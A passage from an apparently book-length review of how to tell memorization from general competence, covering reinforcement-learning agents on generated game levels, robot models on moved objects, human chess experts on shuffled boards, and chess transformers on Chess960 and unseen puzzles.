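| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 | 95.7 | 72.5 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 | 92.7 | 75.6 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 | 90.2 | 78.4 |
| 8,000 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 0.8 | 88.9 | 84.0 |
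| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 | 90.9 | 90.0 |

Both sets of levels come from the same generator, so a difference in difficulty cannot explain the gap. With 100 training levels, the larger network therefore solved about a third of them only because it had trained on them. The recall formula from the previous section gives 98 percent because it also counts levels the agent would have solved anyway. With 4,000 training levels, the gap almost disappears.

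The number of levels an agent needs depends on its network. At 4,000 levels, the smaller network still had a gap of about 12 points between its training and test scores. Part of the narrowing came from a drop in its training score, and a small gap is a good result only if both scores are high.

The number of training levels an agent needs also depends on the game. Cobbe and colleagues tested the larger network, with a memory component added, on randomly generated mazes in which the agent sees only the squares around it. After training on 1,000 mazes, the agent solved 92 percent of them and 68 percent of unseen ones. The gap was still 15 points with 8,000 training mazes, and fell to one point only with 64,000. No standard number of levels guarantees a general skill, and the number that was ample for CoinRun would have left the maze agents well short of one.

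Several standard methods against overfitting reduced the gap in CoinRun. Of the methods Cobbe and colleagues tried separately, adding randomness to the agent's actions during training helped the most. Zhang and colleagues found that random starts and sticky actions in training improved test scores only a little, but Cobbe and colleagues expect the benefit to vary a great deal between games. Randomness that reduces memorization during training can still be useless for testing afterwards whether an agent has memorized.

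### Procgen and the fixed sequence

CoinRun became the first of 16 generated games in the Procgen collection. The games include mazes, shooters and a version of Frogger, and the generator varies the layout, the artwork, and where and when enemies appear. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) describes agents trained on 100 to 100,000 levels of each game. Agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and on new ones. In some games the gap was small only because the agents also played badly on their training levels.

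In many of the games, training scores rose once the number of training levels passed a certain point. This is unusual in machine learning, where a larger training set is normally harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues' explanation is that a large set contains many easy levels, and that what an agent learns on them helps it with the harder ones.

To put scores from different games on a common scale, they also measured how well an agent could do when trained without seeing the screen. In CoinRun, such an agent got half the maximum reward, which corresponds to finding the coin in about half of the levels. The coin is always to the right, so running and jumping in that direction often works. This was a later and somewhat harder version of the game, but if the figure was similar in the original, an agent that solved 67 percent of unseen levels had learned rather little from the picture.

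The same paper includes an experiment that imitates how Atari agents used to be trained. Every episode began at level one of a fixed sequence rather than at a random level. An agent that completed a level moved on to the next, and a single failure ended the episode. The sequence had no end, but agents rarely got past the twentieth level. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, and their training scores rose steadily. The researchers then tested the agents on levels drawn at random from everything the generator could produce, and the scores showed that they had learned almost nothing useful for levels in general.

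The scoring probably makes the contrast look larger than it is. If an agent completes each level independently with probability $p$, the average number it completes before its first failure is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

That is 9 levels for an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time and 1 level for one that succeeds half the time. A moderate difference in skill can therefore become a ninefold difference in score. Even so, the experiment shows why progress through a game is weak evidence of skill. Each new episode gave the agent more practice on the same opening levels, and the agent could reach later levels only by repeating what had worked before.

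### Levels that the generator does not make

In CoinRun and Procgen, the test levels were new but came from the same generator as the training levels. An agent that does well on them may still depend on features that all levels from that generator share. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues checked for this in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) by testing agents trained on generated levels on human-designed ones.

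The researchers used simplified versions of four games, each with five human-designed levels. In Zelda, a dungeon game, an agent trained on only one level scored 6.97 out of 8 on it. On the other four it scored between −0.58 and 0.07, mostly worse than random play. An agent trained on four of the levels scored only 1.91 on the fifth. To get more variety, the researchers wrote a level generator for each game, with difficulty adjustable from 0 to 1, and gave the agent a new level in every episode. In one version the difficulty rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by the same amount after each loss.

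Frogs, a version of Frogger, gave the starkest result. An agent trained with gradually rising difficulty won 57 percent of unseen generated levels at the highest setting, which Justesen and colleagues considered about as hard as the human-designed levels. It won no games on the human-designed levels. One of those five levels has a river on the starting row, which the generator never produces, but they say they do not know why the agent failed on the other four.

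Results were different for Solarfox, in which the player flies around collecting gems. An agent trained at the highest difficulty got about 63 percent of the possible points on generated levels and 45 to 76 percent on the five human-designed levels, although this result comes from a single training run. Results for Zelda were in between. The best agent got about 66 percent of the possible points on hard generated levels and 11 to 47 percent on the human-designed ones.

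By the definitions used here, the Frogs agent had general competence on the kind of levels its generator produces, but no one could detect any on other levels. It had not memorized individual levels, since it won on levels it had never met. Whether such an agent "can play Frogs" depends on which levels count as the same game, and testing only on new random seeds limited the game in advance to the generator's own levels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length guide to the field, concludes that developers should hold out whole scenarios as well as seeds. For a program that manages a computer network, these might be days of heavy traffic or link failures.

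### Simplified Atari games

When an agent fails on a changed game, the change may have made the game harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, avoid much of this problem by making games easier. They change values in the emulated console's memory while a game runs. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, they stop all the cars. In Kangaroo, they remove the monkeys and the coconuts that kill the player. In one version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stands still after it returns the ball.

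The agents had trained for 200 million frames on the ordinary games, with sticky actions at the usual 25 percent. Most scored much lower on the easier versions. On 15 games with one change each, IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its score in 10, and the others generally lost more. The researchers also recruited about 130 people who were not professional players. Each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the changed version for 15. People scored higher on the changed version in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse on Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man, where it altered the maze.

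The human players serve as a control group, and their results make it very unlikely that the changes made most of these games harder. The comparison still favours the people, who always played the changed version last, after more practice, and could keep learning while they played it, whereas the agents' networks were frozen. The researchers also picked the 15 games because most agents did worse on them and they expected people not to, so the figure of 10 out of 15 does not estimate how often agents fail when a game becomes easier. On a wider set of about 30 changes to 17 games, every type of agent also did worse overall, but IMPALA's average remained above that of an expert human.

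*Memorized* may also be the wrong word for what went wrong. In ordinary Pong, the opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that agents rely on this cue. An agent that does so can return the ball in rallies it has never seen, but it fails once the opponent stops moving. Researchers call this a shortcut. Like memorization, it produces a high score that collapses after a change, but an agent with a shortcut would pass a test that only varied the starting position.

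Blüml and colleagues also tested agents given a list of the objects on the screen instead of the raw image. As expected, changes of colour hardly affected these agents. One type, which uses a readable decision tree, lost less than 30 percent in 9 of the 15 games. Most changes to the gameplay still caused large losses, so a better description of the screen removed only some of the shortcuts.

### Robots and moved objects

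Robot researchers have found the same problem with LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks. It tests vision-language-action models, which move a robot arm in response to camera images and a written instruction. The standard test keeps the instruction, objects and goal from training and changes only the objects' starting positions, by amounts too small to notice. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) made larger changes to the objects' positions or appearance, the wording of the instruction, the background, or the task itself.

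The researchers tested three models, OpenVLA, pi0 and pi0.5, which can succeed in more than 90 percent of trials on the standard test. When the researchers moved the objects or changed the task, success rates fell to zero or close to it in most cases. They also moved an object step by step away from its usual place in the simulator. OpenVLA and pi0 failed completely once it was more than 0.2 units away, while the newer pi0.5 had some success up to about 0.4 units. In one group of tasks with changed positions, pi0.5 succeeded in 38 percent of trials and the other two models always failed.

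A score of zero could mean that the new positions were awkward to reach, although Zhou and colleagues kept the changes physically possible. The robot's movements are better evidence of memorization. When the researchers moved an object, the arm reached for the place where the object had been in training. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing that the robot was supposed to pick up, the arm closed on empty air in the usual spot. When they put a can of alphabet soup there instead, the robot picked up the soup. A robot that was only bad at reaching new places would miss in various directions, but this robot's errors all followed the movements it had learned.

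LIBERO-PRO also shows how a steady score can wrongly suggest that a model understands language. The models often kept succeeding when the researchers reworded the instruction. But when the researchers replaced the instruction with a string of random letters, the arm still picked up the salad dressing and put it in the basket. The model was choosing its movements based on how the scene looked, so rewording the instruction made no difference. Testing whether it followed instructions would require an instruction that called for a different action in the same scene.

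Other researchers now use LIBERO-PRO to test new models. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) runs 200 trials for each combination of a task group and a type of change: object appearance, position, wording or task. It reports the four success rates separately, along with their average. The separate rates are more informative because very different models can have the same average. A model that succeeded in 90 percent of trials with new colours or new wording, but in none with moved objects or new tasks, would average 45 percent. A model that succeeded 45 percent of the time under every type of change, including moved objects, would have the same average. Each set of 200 trials covers only ten tasks.

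## Human chess players on random positions

Chess masters can play chess in general, since most games soon reach a position that neither player has seen before. This makes them a useful comparison when interpreting tests of machines. If masters also do worse on shuffled positions, a drop in a machine's score can't by itself show that the machine lacks general competence. Psychologists have run this experiment on people for decades, mostly to test memory. But remembering a position, choosing a good move in it and following the rules are separate abilities, and evidence about one is only weak evidence about the others.

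### Rebuilding a board after five seconds

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon tested a master, a strong club player and a beginner on a task devised by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. Some positions came from published games between advanced players. Chase and Simon made the others by moving the pieces in real positions to random squares.

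On real middlegame positions, which had 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly on the first attempt, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. On the shuffled boards, the master had no advantage, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

Chase and Simon explained this with *chunks*, groups of pieces that a player has stored in long-term memory, such as a castled king behind its pawns. In their theory, a master can keep only about five items in mind at once, like anyone else, but each item can be a whole chunk. A master who remembers 20 pieces would be storing about four in each chunk. Shuffling breaks up the chunks, so the master has to remember single pieces, as a beginner does.

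The master's recall did not depend on having seen the whole position before. In a further test with nine positions from master games, the master recognized four, always within a second, and placed 83 percent of the pieces correctly in those and 79 percent in the others. By the definitions used here, this recall is general competence because it carries over to new positions, but it consists of memorized parts and probably extends only to positions that contain those parts.

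The same test shows how much scores can vary between sets of real positions. All three players scored 15 to 19 points higher on these nine positions than on the original ones, some of which were taken from the middle of an exchange of pieces. The master had complained that such positions made little sense.

### The advantage that survives

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, pooled 13 experiments in which players saw random positions for 3 to 10 seconds. The strongest group remembered more than the weakest in 12 of them. If skill made no difference, a result at least this one-sided would occur fewer than two times in a thousand. The one exception was Chase and Simon's experiment, in which the master placed about two pieces and the beginner three. Psychology textbooks repeated its finding that experts lose their whole advantage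 on random boards, although it tested only three people, each of whom rebuilt two shuffled middlegames and two shuffled endgames from memory.

Stronger players keep only a small advantage on random positions. Players rated 400 Elo points higher correctly placed roughly one more piece on random boards, compared with about five more on real ones. Most of the individual experiments had too few players to detect such a small effect, which is probably why researchers took it for zero. Gobet and Simon also considered whether masters do better because they guess more often. This is unlikely, because masters in their own five-second tests put no more pieces on wrong squares than weaker players did.

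*Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) extends the question to other skills, including programmers' recall of lines of code in random order and musicians' recall of shuffled notes. Experts beat novices in 49 of the 55 experiments reviewed. Across the 28 groups with enough data (903 people), the average correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Small studies with weak results often go unpublished, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.29, with a 95 percent interval from 0.17 to 0.41. A correlation of 0.29 means that expertise accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation in recall between people.

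The advantage was largest in music, with a correlation of 0.69. Sala and Gobet suspect that shuffling had not made the music very random. In one set of experiments, for instance, people saw five notes that could each stand in only nine places, whereas a chess piece can stand on any of 64 squares. The size of an expert's remaining advantage therefore depends partly on how thoroughly the material is shuffled, which may differ a great deal between two tests that both use "random" material.

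### Why familiar groups appear by chance

Chunks seem to be tied to particular squares. In a companion paper, *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, Gobet and Simon (1996) showed 25 players mirror images of real positions. Swapping left and right keeps every attack and defence intact and, apart from castling rights, doesn't change which side is winning, but it puts the pieces on less usual squares. Masters placed 77 percent of pieces correctly when left and right were as usual and 63 percent when they were swapped. Scores fell from 50 to 39 percent for the middle group and from 35 to 28 percent for the weakest. Masters lost the most points, but each group lost about a fifth of its score. Even players who undoubtedly understood the chess therefore did worse after a change that left its content almost untouched.

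Because chunks are tied to squares, one can estimate how often they turn up on a shuffled board. Take a board with one white king and six white pawns among its pieces. The probability that the king lands on its usual castled square, g1, with a pawn directly in front of it on g2 is

$$\frac{1}{64} \times \frac{6}{63} \approx \frac{1}{670}.$$

Adding a pawn on h2 lowers the probability to about 1 in 8,300, and adding another on f2 lowers it to about 1 in 127,000. A player who knows 1,000 pairs as likely as the first one should find one or two of them on an average shuffled board. A player who knows 1,000 groups of four as likely as the last would find one on fewer than one board in a hundred. Shuffling destroys nearly all the large groups but leaves a few of the small ones, and a master knows more small groups than a beginner. Chase and Simon's often-cited estimate is that a master knows about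 50,000 chunks, and the mirror-image results support that order of magnitude.

Gobet and Simon tested this account with a computer program that learned patterns from grandmaster games and had no other knowledge of chess. As its store grew to 70,000 patterns, its recall of random boards slowly rose to 23 percent. Stored patterns alone can therefore produce an advantage on random boards. They may not explain all of the human advantage, since some of the groups that people remembered don't seem to match any stored pattern. For example, a white pawn can never stand on the corner square a1 in a real game, but players may have remembered such a group by describing it to themselves as three white pawns on a diagonal starting from a1. Strong players may have better methods for describing odd positions, or may know the board's geometry better.

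Randomization therefore weakens the contribution of memory without removing it. A position can also be new and still consist of familiar parts. Gobet and Simon describe an experiment in which the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma joined quarters of four different real positions, keeping each quarter in its original place on the board. Players remembered these hybrids about as well as positions from real games, even though some of the hybrids were illegal. When Saariluoma instead moved all four quarters of a position to new places, players recalled it only slightly better than random boards. Checking only that a position is missing from a database, as Pleiss and colleagues did for some of their positions, therefore doesn't show that its parts are unfamiliar.

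### Choosing a move

Someone who can't remember a board may still play well on it, because the board stays in view during a game. But familiar patterns do seem to help players choose moves. De Groot found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, or fewer, but better ones. *Perception in Chess* attributes this to rapid recognition of patterns.

The best evidence that familiarity affects players' moves comes from comparing familiar and unfamiliar real positions. *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009) describes how expert players who specialized in different openings solved problems from their own openings and from others. On their own openings, they performed about as well as players one standard deviation stronger in general skill. A test that used only openings they didn't play would have made them look weaker, even though their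 chess ability had not changed.

Familiarity can also mislead experts. *Inflexibility of experts--reality or myth?* describes experiments in which chess players tried to solve problems that had a well-known solution and a better, less familiar one. Seeing the well-known solution kept even experts from finding the better one, and lowered their performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker. The strongest experts were the least affected. Cheng and colleagues noticed a similar error in language models that carried part of an old solution over to a changed problem. The human result suggests that a system can make this error and still have a good deal of general skill.

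There is little direct evidence about which moves people choose on shuffled boards. Barr's (2024) master's thesis, *An Analysis of Expertise-Induced Amnesia*, gave players four minutes to choose a move in each of four positions. A move scored Stockfish's evaluation, in the engine's own units, if Stockfish listed it among the best moves, and zero otherwise. On real positions, players rated above 1,900 averaged 0.62 and players rated below 1,400 averaged 0.23. On shuffled positions the averages were 0.46 and 0.37, so shuffling appears to have removed most of the difference.

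But each group had only five players, and one shuffled position had a single listed move, worth 6.9, which one of the weaker players found and none of the stronger players did. Without that answer, the weaker group would have averaged 0.03, and the difference between the groups would have been slightly larger on shuffled positions than on real ones. The experiment therefore can't show whether strong players keep their advantage in choosing moves on shuffled positions. A larger version would be valuable, partly because tests of language models on shuffled boards lack a human comparison.

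### Unfamiliar symbols and the rules

A player can also know the rules perfectly but apply them slowly to an unfamiliar display. Reingold and Sheridan (2023), in *Chess Expertise Reflects Domain-specific Perceptual Processing*, showed 18 experts and 24 novices six miniature boards at a time, each with a king and two possible attackers. The players had to find the one board with a double check, where both pieces attacked the king at once. In half the trials, letters such as N for knight replaced the usual symbols.

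| Group | Time with symbols | Time with letters | Errors with symbols | Errors with letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.6 s | 4.8 s | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Novices | 4.9 s | 5.5 s | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The letters slowed the experts by about 31 percent and the novices by about 12 percent, so the experts' lead shrank from 1.3 seconds to 0.8. Reingold and Sheridan conclude that part of an expert's quick recognition is tied to the look of the pieces. But the letters had no significant effect on accuracy, and both groups made errors in fewer than 1 percent of trials. A test that measured only accuracy would have missed the slowdown, though under a strict time limit the slowdown might have caused errors.

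Players had to know how the pieces attack but did not have to make legal moves, and a board of 16 squares with three pieces is far easier to check than a full one. The results are therefore indirect evidence about whether players follow the rules. They suggest that people who know how a knight moves can still apply that knowledge when the knight looks different. A program that plays legally on ordinary boards but makes illegal moves on strange ones fails differently from these players, who slowed down.

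### Skill and difficulty in Chess960

Chess960 is a milder change than a fully shuffled board. The pawns start on their usual squares and a castled king ends up on its usual square, so many familiar groups of pieces can reappear once the pieces have moved out. Memorized opening sequences are of little use, but many of the chunks a player has learned should still help, so skill at ordinary chess should carry over quite well.

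The available figures support this, but only weakly. *Correspondence Chess Ratings and Chess960* (2012), a blog post, counts the results of 488 games from a Chess960 event run by the International Correspondence Chess Federation. The higher-rated player tended to win, and the ratings apparently came from ordinary chess. The post includes no significance test. Correspondence players also have days to think about a move and may consult engines, so the games are poor evidence of how well people play unaided at the board.

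Under the Elo formula, a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76 percent. If such players scored clearly less than that in Chess960, the shortfall would suggest that part of their rating advantage came from memorized openings, provided the comparison was otherwise fair.

Individual starts are often unbalanced. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (Barthelemy, 2025) gives revised figures for the engine evaluations that Colodro described. White had the advantage in all but one of the starts, and the average was 0.33 of a pawn. Individual starts ranged from 0.18 in Black's favour to 0.81 in White's. A player who gets White in one of the more lopsided starts therefore has a larger advantage than usual, and the extra advantage doesn't come from skill or memory.

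Barthelemy also measured how hard it is to pick out the best move. If the engine rates the best move $\Delta$ centipawns above the second best, the decision has a complexity, in bits, of

$$S = \log_2\left(1 + e^{-\Delta/10}\right).$$

Two equally good moves give 1 bit, a gap of 10 centipawns between them gives about 0.45, and a gap of 50 gives almost zero. The total over the first ten moves by each side ranged from 2.6 to 17.2 bits across the starts, with an average of 9.7. The ordinary setup had 11.2 bits, higher than about 72 percent of the starts. On this measure, Chess960 is on average slightly simpler than ordinary chess, so greater complexity would not explain why players did worse in it overall.

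The measure is only a rough guide to difficulty. In fast online games, strong players generally took longer over moves when the gap between the best and second-best moves was small. But a small gap also means that the second-best move is almost as good, so a start can have a high total and still be easy to play reasonably well.

Rankings of single starts are also unstable. In the earlier version of the study, which Colodro used, the ordinary setup ranked near the middle for complexity, and a different start was the most complex. In the revised version, White's advantage in the start that favours White most falls from 0.81 of a pawn to about 0.5 when Stockfish searches 40 half-moves deep instead of 30. The averages over all 960 starts barely change with search depth. A fair test of players or programs should therefore use many starts and have the same opponents play each one twice, with colours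 reversed.

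## Chess models whose training games are known

When researchers train a small chess model on a public collection of games, anyone can check whether a test position was in the training set. Most such models learn from games on Lichess, a free chess website that publishes its users' games. The same check is not possible for a chess master, because nobody can list every position a master has studied. Pleiss and colleagues also could not guarantee that their unusual boards were absent from the training data of the commercial language models they tested.

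These models are transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They read their input once and output a move, whereas Stockfish searches many possible continuations before it moves. The models differ from one another in two ways that affect how to interpret a fall in score. Some read the current position, while others read only the list of moves so far and have to work out the position. Some learned from Stockfish's evaluations, and others learned to predict the next move in human games.

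### Ratings in standard chess and Chess960

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish to estimate the player's chance of winning after each legal move in every position from 10 million Lichess games, allowing 50 milliseconds per move. This gave about 15 billion estimates for some 530 million positions. They trained transformers of three sizes to reproduce the estimates. To play, the program chooses the legal move with the highest estimated chance of winning.

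The models did much more than store positions. About 15 percent of the boards in a set of new games also appeared in the training set, mostly from the first few moves. The overlap was only 1.3 percent for a set of 10,000 chess puzzles, yet the largest model solved 95 percent of the puzzles and the smallest solved 89 percent. This counts as general competence under the definitions used here, at least on the kinds of positions that arise in ordinary chess.

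Chess960 differed more from the models' training data. Ruoss and colleagues had their smallest model, which has 9 million parameters (adjustable weights), play Chess960 on Lichess. Against other programs, it was rated 2054 at standard chess and 1539 at Chess960. The researchers conclude that the change was too great for their models to handle.

A lead of 515 points would mean an expected score of about 95 percent within a single pool of players. But Lichess rates Chess960 separately, so the two ratings come from different pools and are not directly comparable. The pool can make a large difference. In the same paper, the largest model's rating at standard chess was 2895 when it played only people and 2299 when it played mostly programs, a difference of 596 points.

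Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons why the model's rating is lower against programs than against people. People often resign lost games, while programs play on, and the model sometimes fails to win from a winning position. People on Lichess rarely play programs, so the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. Programs may also punish tactical mistakes more severely than people do.

The smallest model earned both of its ratings against programs, so a difference between human and program opponents can't explain the drop. But the programs that play Chess960 may not be the same ones that play standard chess, and the paper gives no margin of error for either rating. The model also had not been trained on castling from unusual squares. The 515-point drop is large enough that the model probably did play worse, but it is not a good measure of how much worse.

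### Legal moves from shuffled starts

A player who has learned the rules should be able to make legal moves from any position. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested this with a 270-million-parameter model of the same design. They trained it on the same positions but had it predict Stockfish's best move directly. This model can choose illegal moves, so its errors show how well it has learned the rules.

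Before training, the researchers removed all positions in which a side had more pieces of one type than it starts with, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. These positions arise only when a pawn reaches the far end of the board and promotes to another piece. They made up about 2.5 million of 528 million positions. Removing them let the researchers test the model on whole categories of position that were absent from its training data.

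| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary games | 100% | 56.3% |
| Extra pieces after promotion | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starts | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Shuffled starts without the Chess960 rules | 97.0% | 22.8% |
| Up to 15 knights and 4 rooks for White | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The figures for shuffled starts are less impressive than they look because only the back row changes, which leaves all 16 ordinary pawn moves legal. Even a program that always moved the d-pawn two squares with its first move would score 100 percent.

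Mészáros and colleagues' model chose a legal first move in 925 of the 959 unusual Chess960 starts, moving a pawn in 851 and a knight in 74. If the 34 illegal choices were all attempts to move a piece other than a pawn, only 74 of its 108 piece moves were legal, or about 69 percent. A legal first move from a shuffled start therefore mostly shows that the model plays familiar pawn moves.

The model moved the pawn on the c-file or d-file two squares in 72 percent of the starting positions. Stockfish did so in 28 percent and varied its choice much more. If the model had chosen each move with the same frequency but ignored the arrangement of the pieces, it would have agreed with Stockfish about 12 percent of the time. It agreed 23 percent of the time, so its choice of pawn move depended to some extent on the arrangement.

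Complete games test the rules better because the pieces have to move. In a tournament against Stockfish, 99.36 percent of the model's moves were legal in Chess960, compared with 99.92 percent in standard chess. If errors were independent, the model would make at least one illegal move in about 23 percent of 40-move games in Chess960 and about 3 percent in standard chess.

The positions with extra pieces are also good evidence, since no standard first move can help. On 1,000 puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops, the model made only four illegal moves. Each time it moved a *pinned* piece, one that may not move because it shields its own king from attack. One of these was a queen move that would have been checkmate if the queen had not been pinned. A pinned piece appeared in 342 of the puzzles, so the model nearly always followed this rule too.

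On the boards crowded with knights, 90 percent of the model's moves were legal, but only 14 percent were among Stockfish's ten best. A model can therefore apply the rules for moving pieces to a very strange board and still choose poor moves.

### How the opponents affect the result

Mészáros and colleagues also measured playing strength in two ways, on Lichess and in a tournament, and the results seem to contradict each other. On Lichess, the model played whoever accepted a game. In the tournament, it played 100 games against each of Stockfish's five weakest settings, numbered 0 to 4. Tournament ratings average zero by design.

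| Measure | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Lichess rating | 1550 ± 45 | 1571 ± 51 |
| Tournament rating | +88 ± 26 | −110 ± 26 |
| Place among six players | 3rd | 5th |
| Tournament score | 61% | 36% |

The model's Lichess ratings did not fall when the pieces' starting positions changed, but its tournament rating fell by 198 points. Because the tournament ratings average zero, the engines' ratings had to rise as the model's fell, so the model dropped about 237 points relative to the average of the five engines.

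Because Elo ratings are relative, the opponents' losses matter too. Suppose that switching to Chess960 costs the model $d_M$ points of strength and costs its opponents $d_O$. The measured change in the model's rating is then

$$\Delta R = -(d_M - d_O).$$

If a model and its opponents both lose 200 points of strength, the model's rating doesn't change. In Chess960, people lose most of the benefit of the openings they know, while Stockfish searches for good moves as it did before. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the model's results against people and engines differed because people lost strength along with the model and the engines did not.

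The tournament gives some support to the second half of this explanation. The strongest Stockfish setting was 458 points above the weakest in standard chess and 467 points above it in Chess960. The engines' relative strengths therefore barely changed, as expected if random starts hardly affected them. This doesn't prove that $d_O$ was zero, since all five could have lost the same amount, but there is little reason to expect such a loss in engines that depend on search.

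The first half has weaker support, because the model's opponents on Lichess also differed between standard chess and Chess960. Only 14 percent of its fast standard games were against people, compared with 57 percent of its Chess960 games. Since the largest model in the study by Ruoss and colleagues had a much higher rating against people than against programs, the larger share of people in Chess960 may have hidden a loss of strength. The average opponent was also rated much higher in Chess960, at 2041 instead of 1572.

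The model's score in its Chess960 games, 30 percent counting draws as half, does not fit well with its reported rating of 1571 either. Against opponents all rated 2041, that score would suggest a rating of about 1890. A wide spread in opponents' ratings could produce the discrepancy, with the model beating weak players and losing to very strong ones. With only 100 games and no control over who played, the Lichess rating is poor evidence that the model kept its strength.

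The tournament's standard games began from well-known openings. In the Chess960 games, full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides before the model took over. The model's lower rating in Chess960 therefore came from its play after those moves, which suggests that its skill depended on familiar middlegames as well as familiar openings.

Stockfish is the better opponent for measuring how much strength the model lost, because its own strength stays nearly constant. Human opponents are useful for finding out whether the model lost more than a person would. A study could answer both questions by having people with ratings near the model's play the same Stockfish settings in both games. If they also dropped by about 237 points, the model's drop would not be evidence that it depends on memory more than they do.

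### Mate puzzles absent from the training set

Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, argues that success on positions missing from the training set doesn't show an understanding of chess. Testers often use such positions to try to rule out memorization. Tang trained three versions of KinGPT, a 25-million-parameter model, each on a different training set containing only positions paired with their best moves.

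The test used 300 puzzles in which the player can force checkmate in one, two or three moves. A mate in three requires three correct moves in a row, so the puzzles contain 600 positions in all. Tang kept the test positions out of the puzzles used for training.

| Source of training positions | Number of positions | Correct moves | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichess puzzles | 13,341,057 | 81.7% | 98.5% |
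| Games between Stockfish engines | 54,681 | 2.2% | 28.3% |
| Both | 13,395,738 | 84.6% | 99.5% |

The version trained on puzzles found slightly more correct moves than Stockfish's weakest setting, which found 79.3 percent. It also did far better than ChessGPT, a language model with 3 billion parameters that other researchers had trained further on chess games and writing about chess. ChessGPT's better version found 27.9 percent. ChessGPT's developers had cited success at puzzles as an example of its ability to understand and apply the rules.

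Tang argues that KinGPT, which has learned only to answer puzzles, can beat models with supposedly broader chess knowledge, so a high puzzle score can't show that a model has this knowledge. Tang concludes that pattern-matching largely explains such scores. The first step is sound, because if a narrow skill is enough for a high score, the score is weak evidence of anything wider. But it doesn't follow that the larger models lack understanding.

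The version trained on Stockfish's games seems to strengthen the case. It also learned to find the best move, but its training positions came from ordinary games, and it failed almost completely on puzzles. The successful version may have learned only the patterns typical of puzzles, which ordinary games don't teach.

But the unsuccessful version had 244 times fewer training positions, and fewer than a third of its moves were legal. A model that hasn't learned how the pieces move can't be used to test whether skill carries over from games to puzzles. It trained on 25 billion characters, or about 457,000 for every position. Even if a position and its best move took up 100 characters, the model would have seen each pair more than 4,500 times. The agents trained on only 100 CoinRun levels also saw a small set of examples many times.

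Other chess models show that the number of training positions matters a great deal. Ruoss and colleagues found that their larger networks began to memorize when trained on 10,000 games, even though those games contained about ten times as many positions as KinGPT's unsuccessful version had. Their models trained on all 10 million games solved most puzzles without having trained on a puzzle collection. The model that Mészáros and colleagues trained on 525 million positions from ordinary games solved 59 percent of its puzzles from start to finish.

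Enough ordinary games can therefore teach a model to solve puzzles. Tang acknowledges that the comparison doesn't refute work with much larger sets of games, and suggests only that a model may need many game positions to learn puzzle skill. To separate the effect of the number of positions from that of their source, researchers could train one model on 54,681 puzzle positions and another on 13 million game positions.

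Pattern-matching is compatible with general competence, as chess masters' use of chunks shows. KinGPT's skill carries over to mate puzzles that were not in its training data, so it counts as general competence on puzzles of that type. Tang tested the model only on puzzles, so the results don't show how far the skill extends beyond them.

Testing a model on an unseen position rules out only recall of that exact position, since its parts may be familiar, as in Saariluoma's hybrid boards. Many checkmates share the same arrangement around the king and differ only elsewhere on the board. KinGPT's text description of a position also includes the move number, so a filter that compares whole descriptions would treat the same board at two different move numbers as two positions. Every test position also contains a forced mate, and knowing this in advance helps. A model trained only on puzzles can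 learn to look for a decisive move every time, even though there often isn't one in an ordinary game.

A more demanding test would take a puzzle and add a defending piece so that the usual mating move no longer works. A player who checks the consequences will choose another move, while one who only recognizes the pattern will play the mating move anyway, much as Mészáros and colleagues' model did when it tried to give checkmate with a pinned queen. This test would show more about how KinGPT solves puzzles than new positions in which the familiar move is still correct.

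### Random openings and imitation of weak players

A model can also play badly from an unusual start because it predicts that bad moves will come next. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports evidence of this in a model trained on 16 million human games from Lichess. The model reads a game's moves as text and predicts the next character. It learned without being given a board or the rules.

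The larger of two versions, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8 percent of the time. In a random sample of 100 of its games, every one had diverged from all the training games by the tenth turn, so the model was not replaying games from its training set.

Karvonen then had the models play 5,000 games against Stockfish's weakest setting from the normal start, and another 5,000 from positions reached by 20 random legal moves. The larger model's win rate, with draws counted as half a win, fell from 69.6 to 16.7 percent, and the smaller model's fell from 49.6 to 15.7 percent. Taken alone, these results suggest that the models had learned only what to do in familiar positions.

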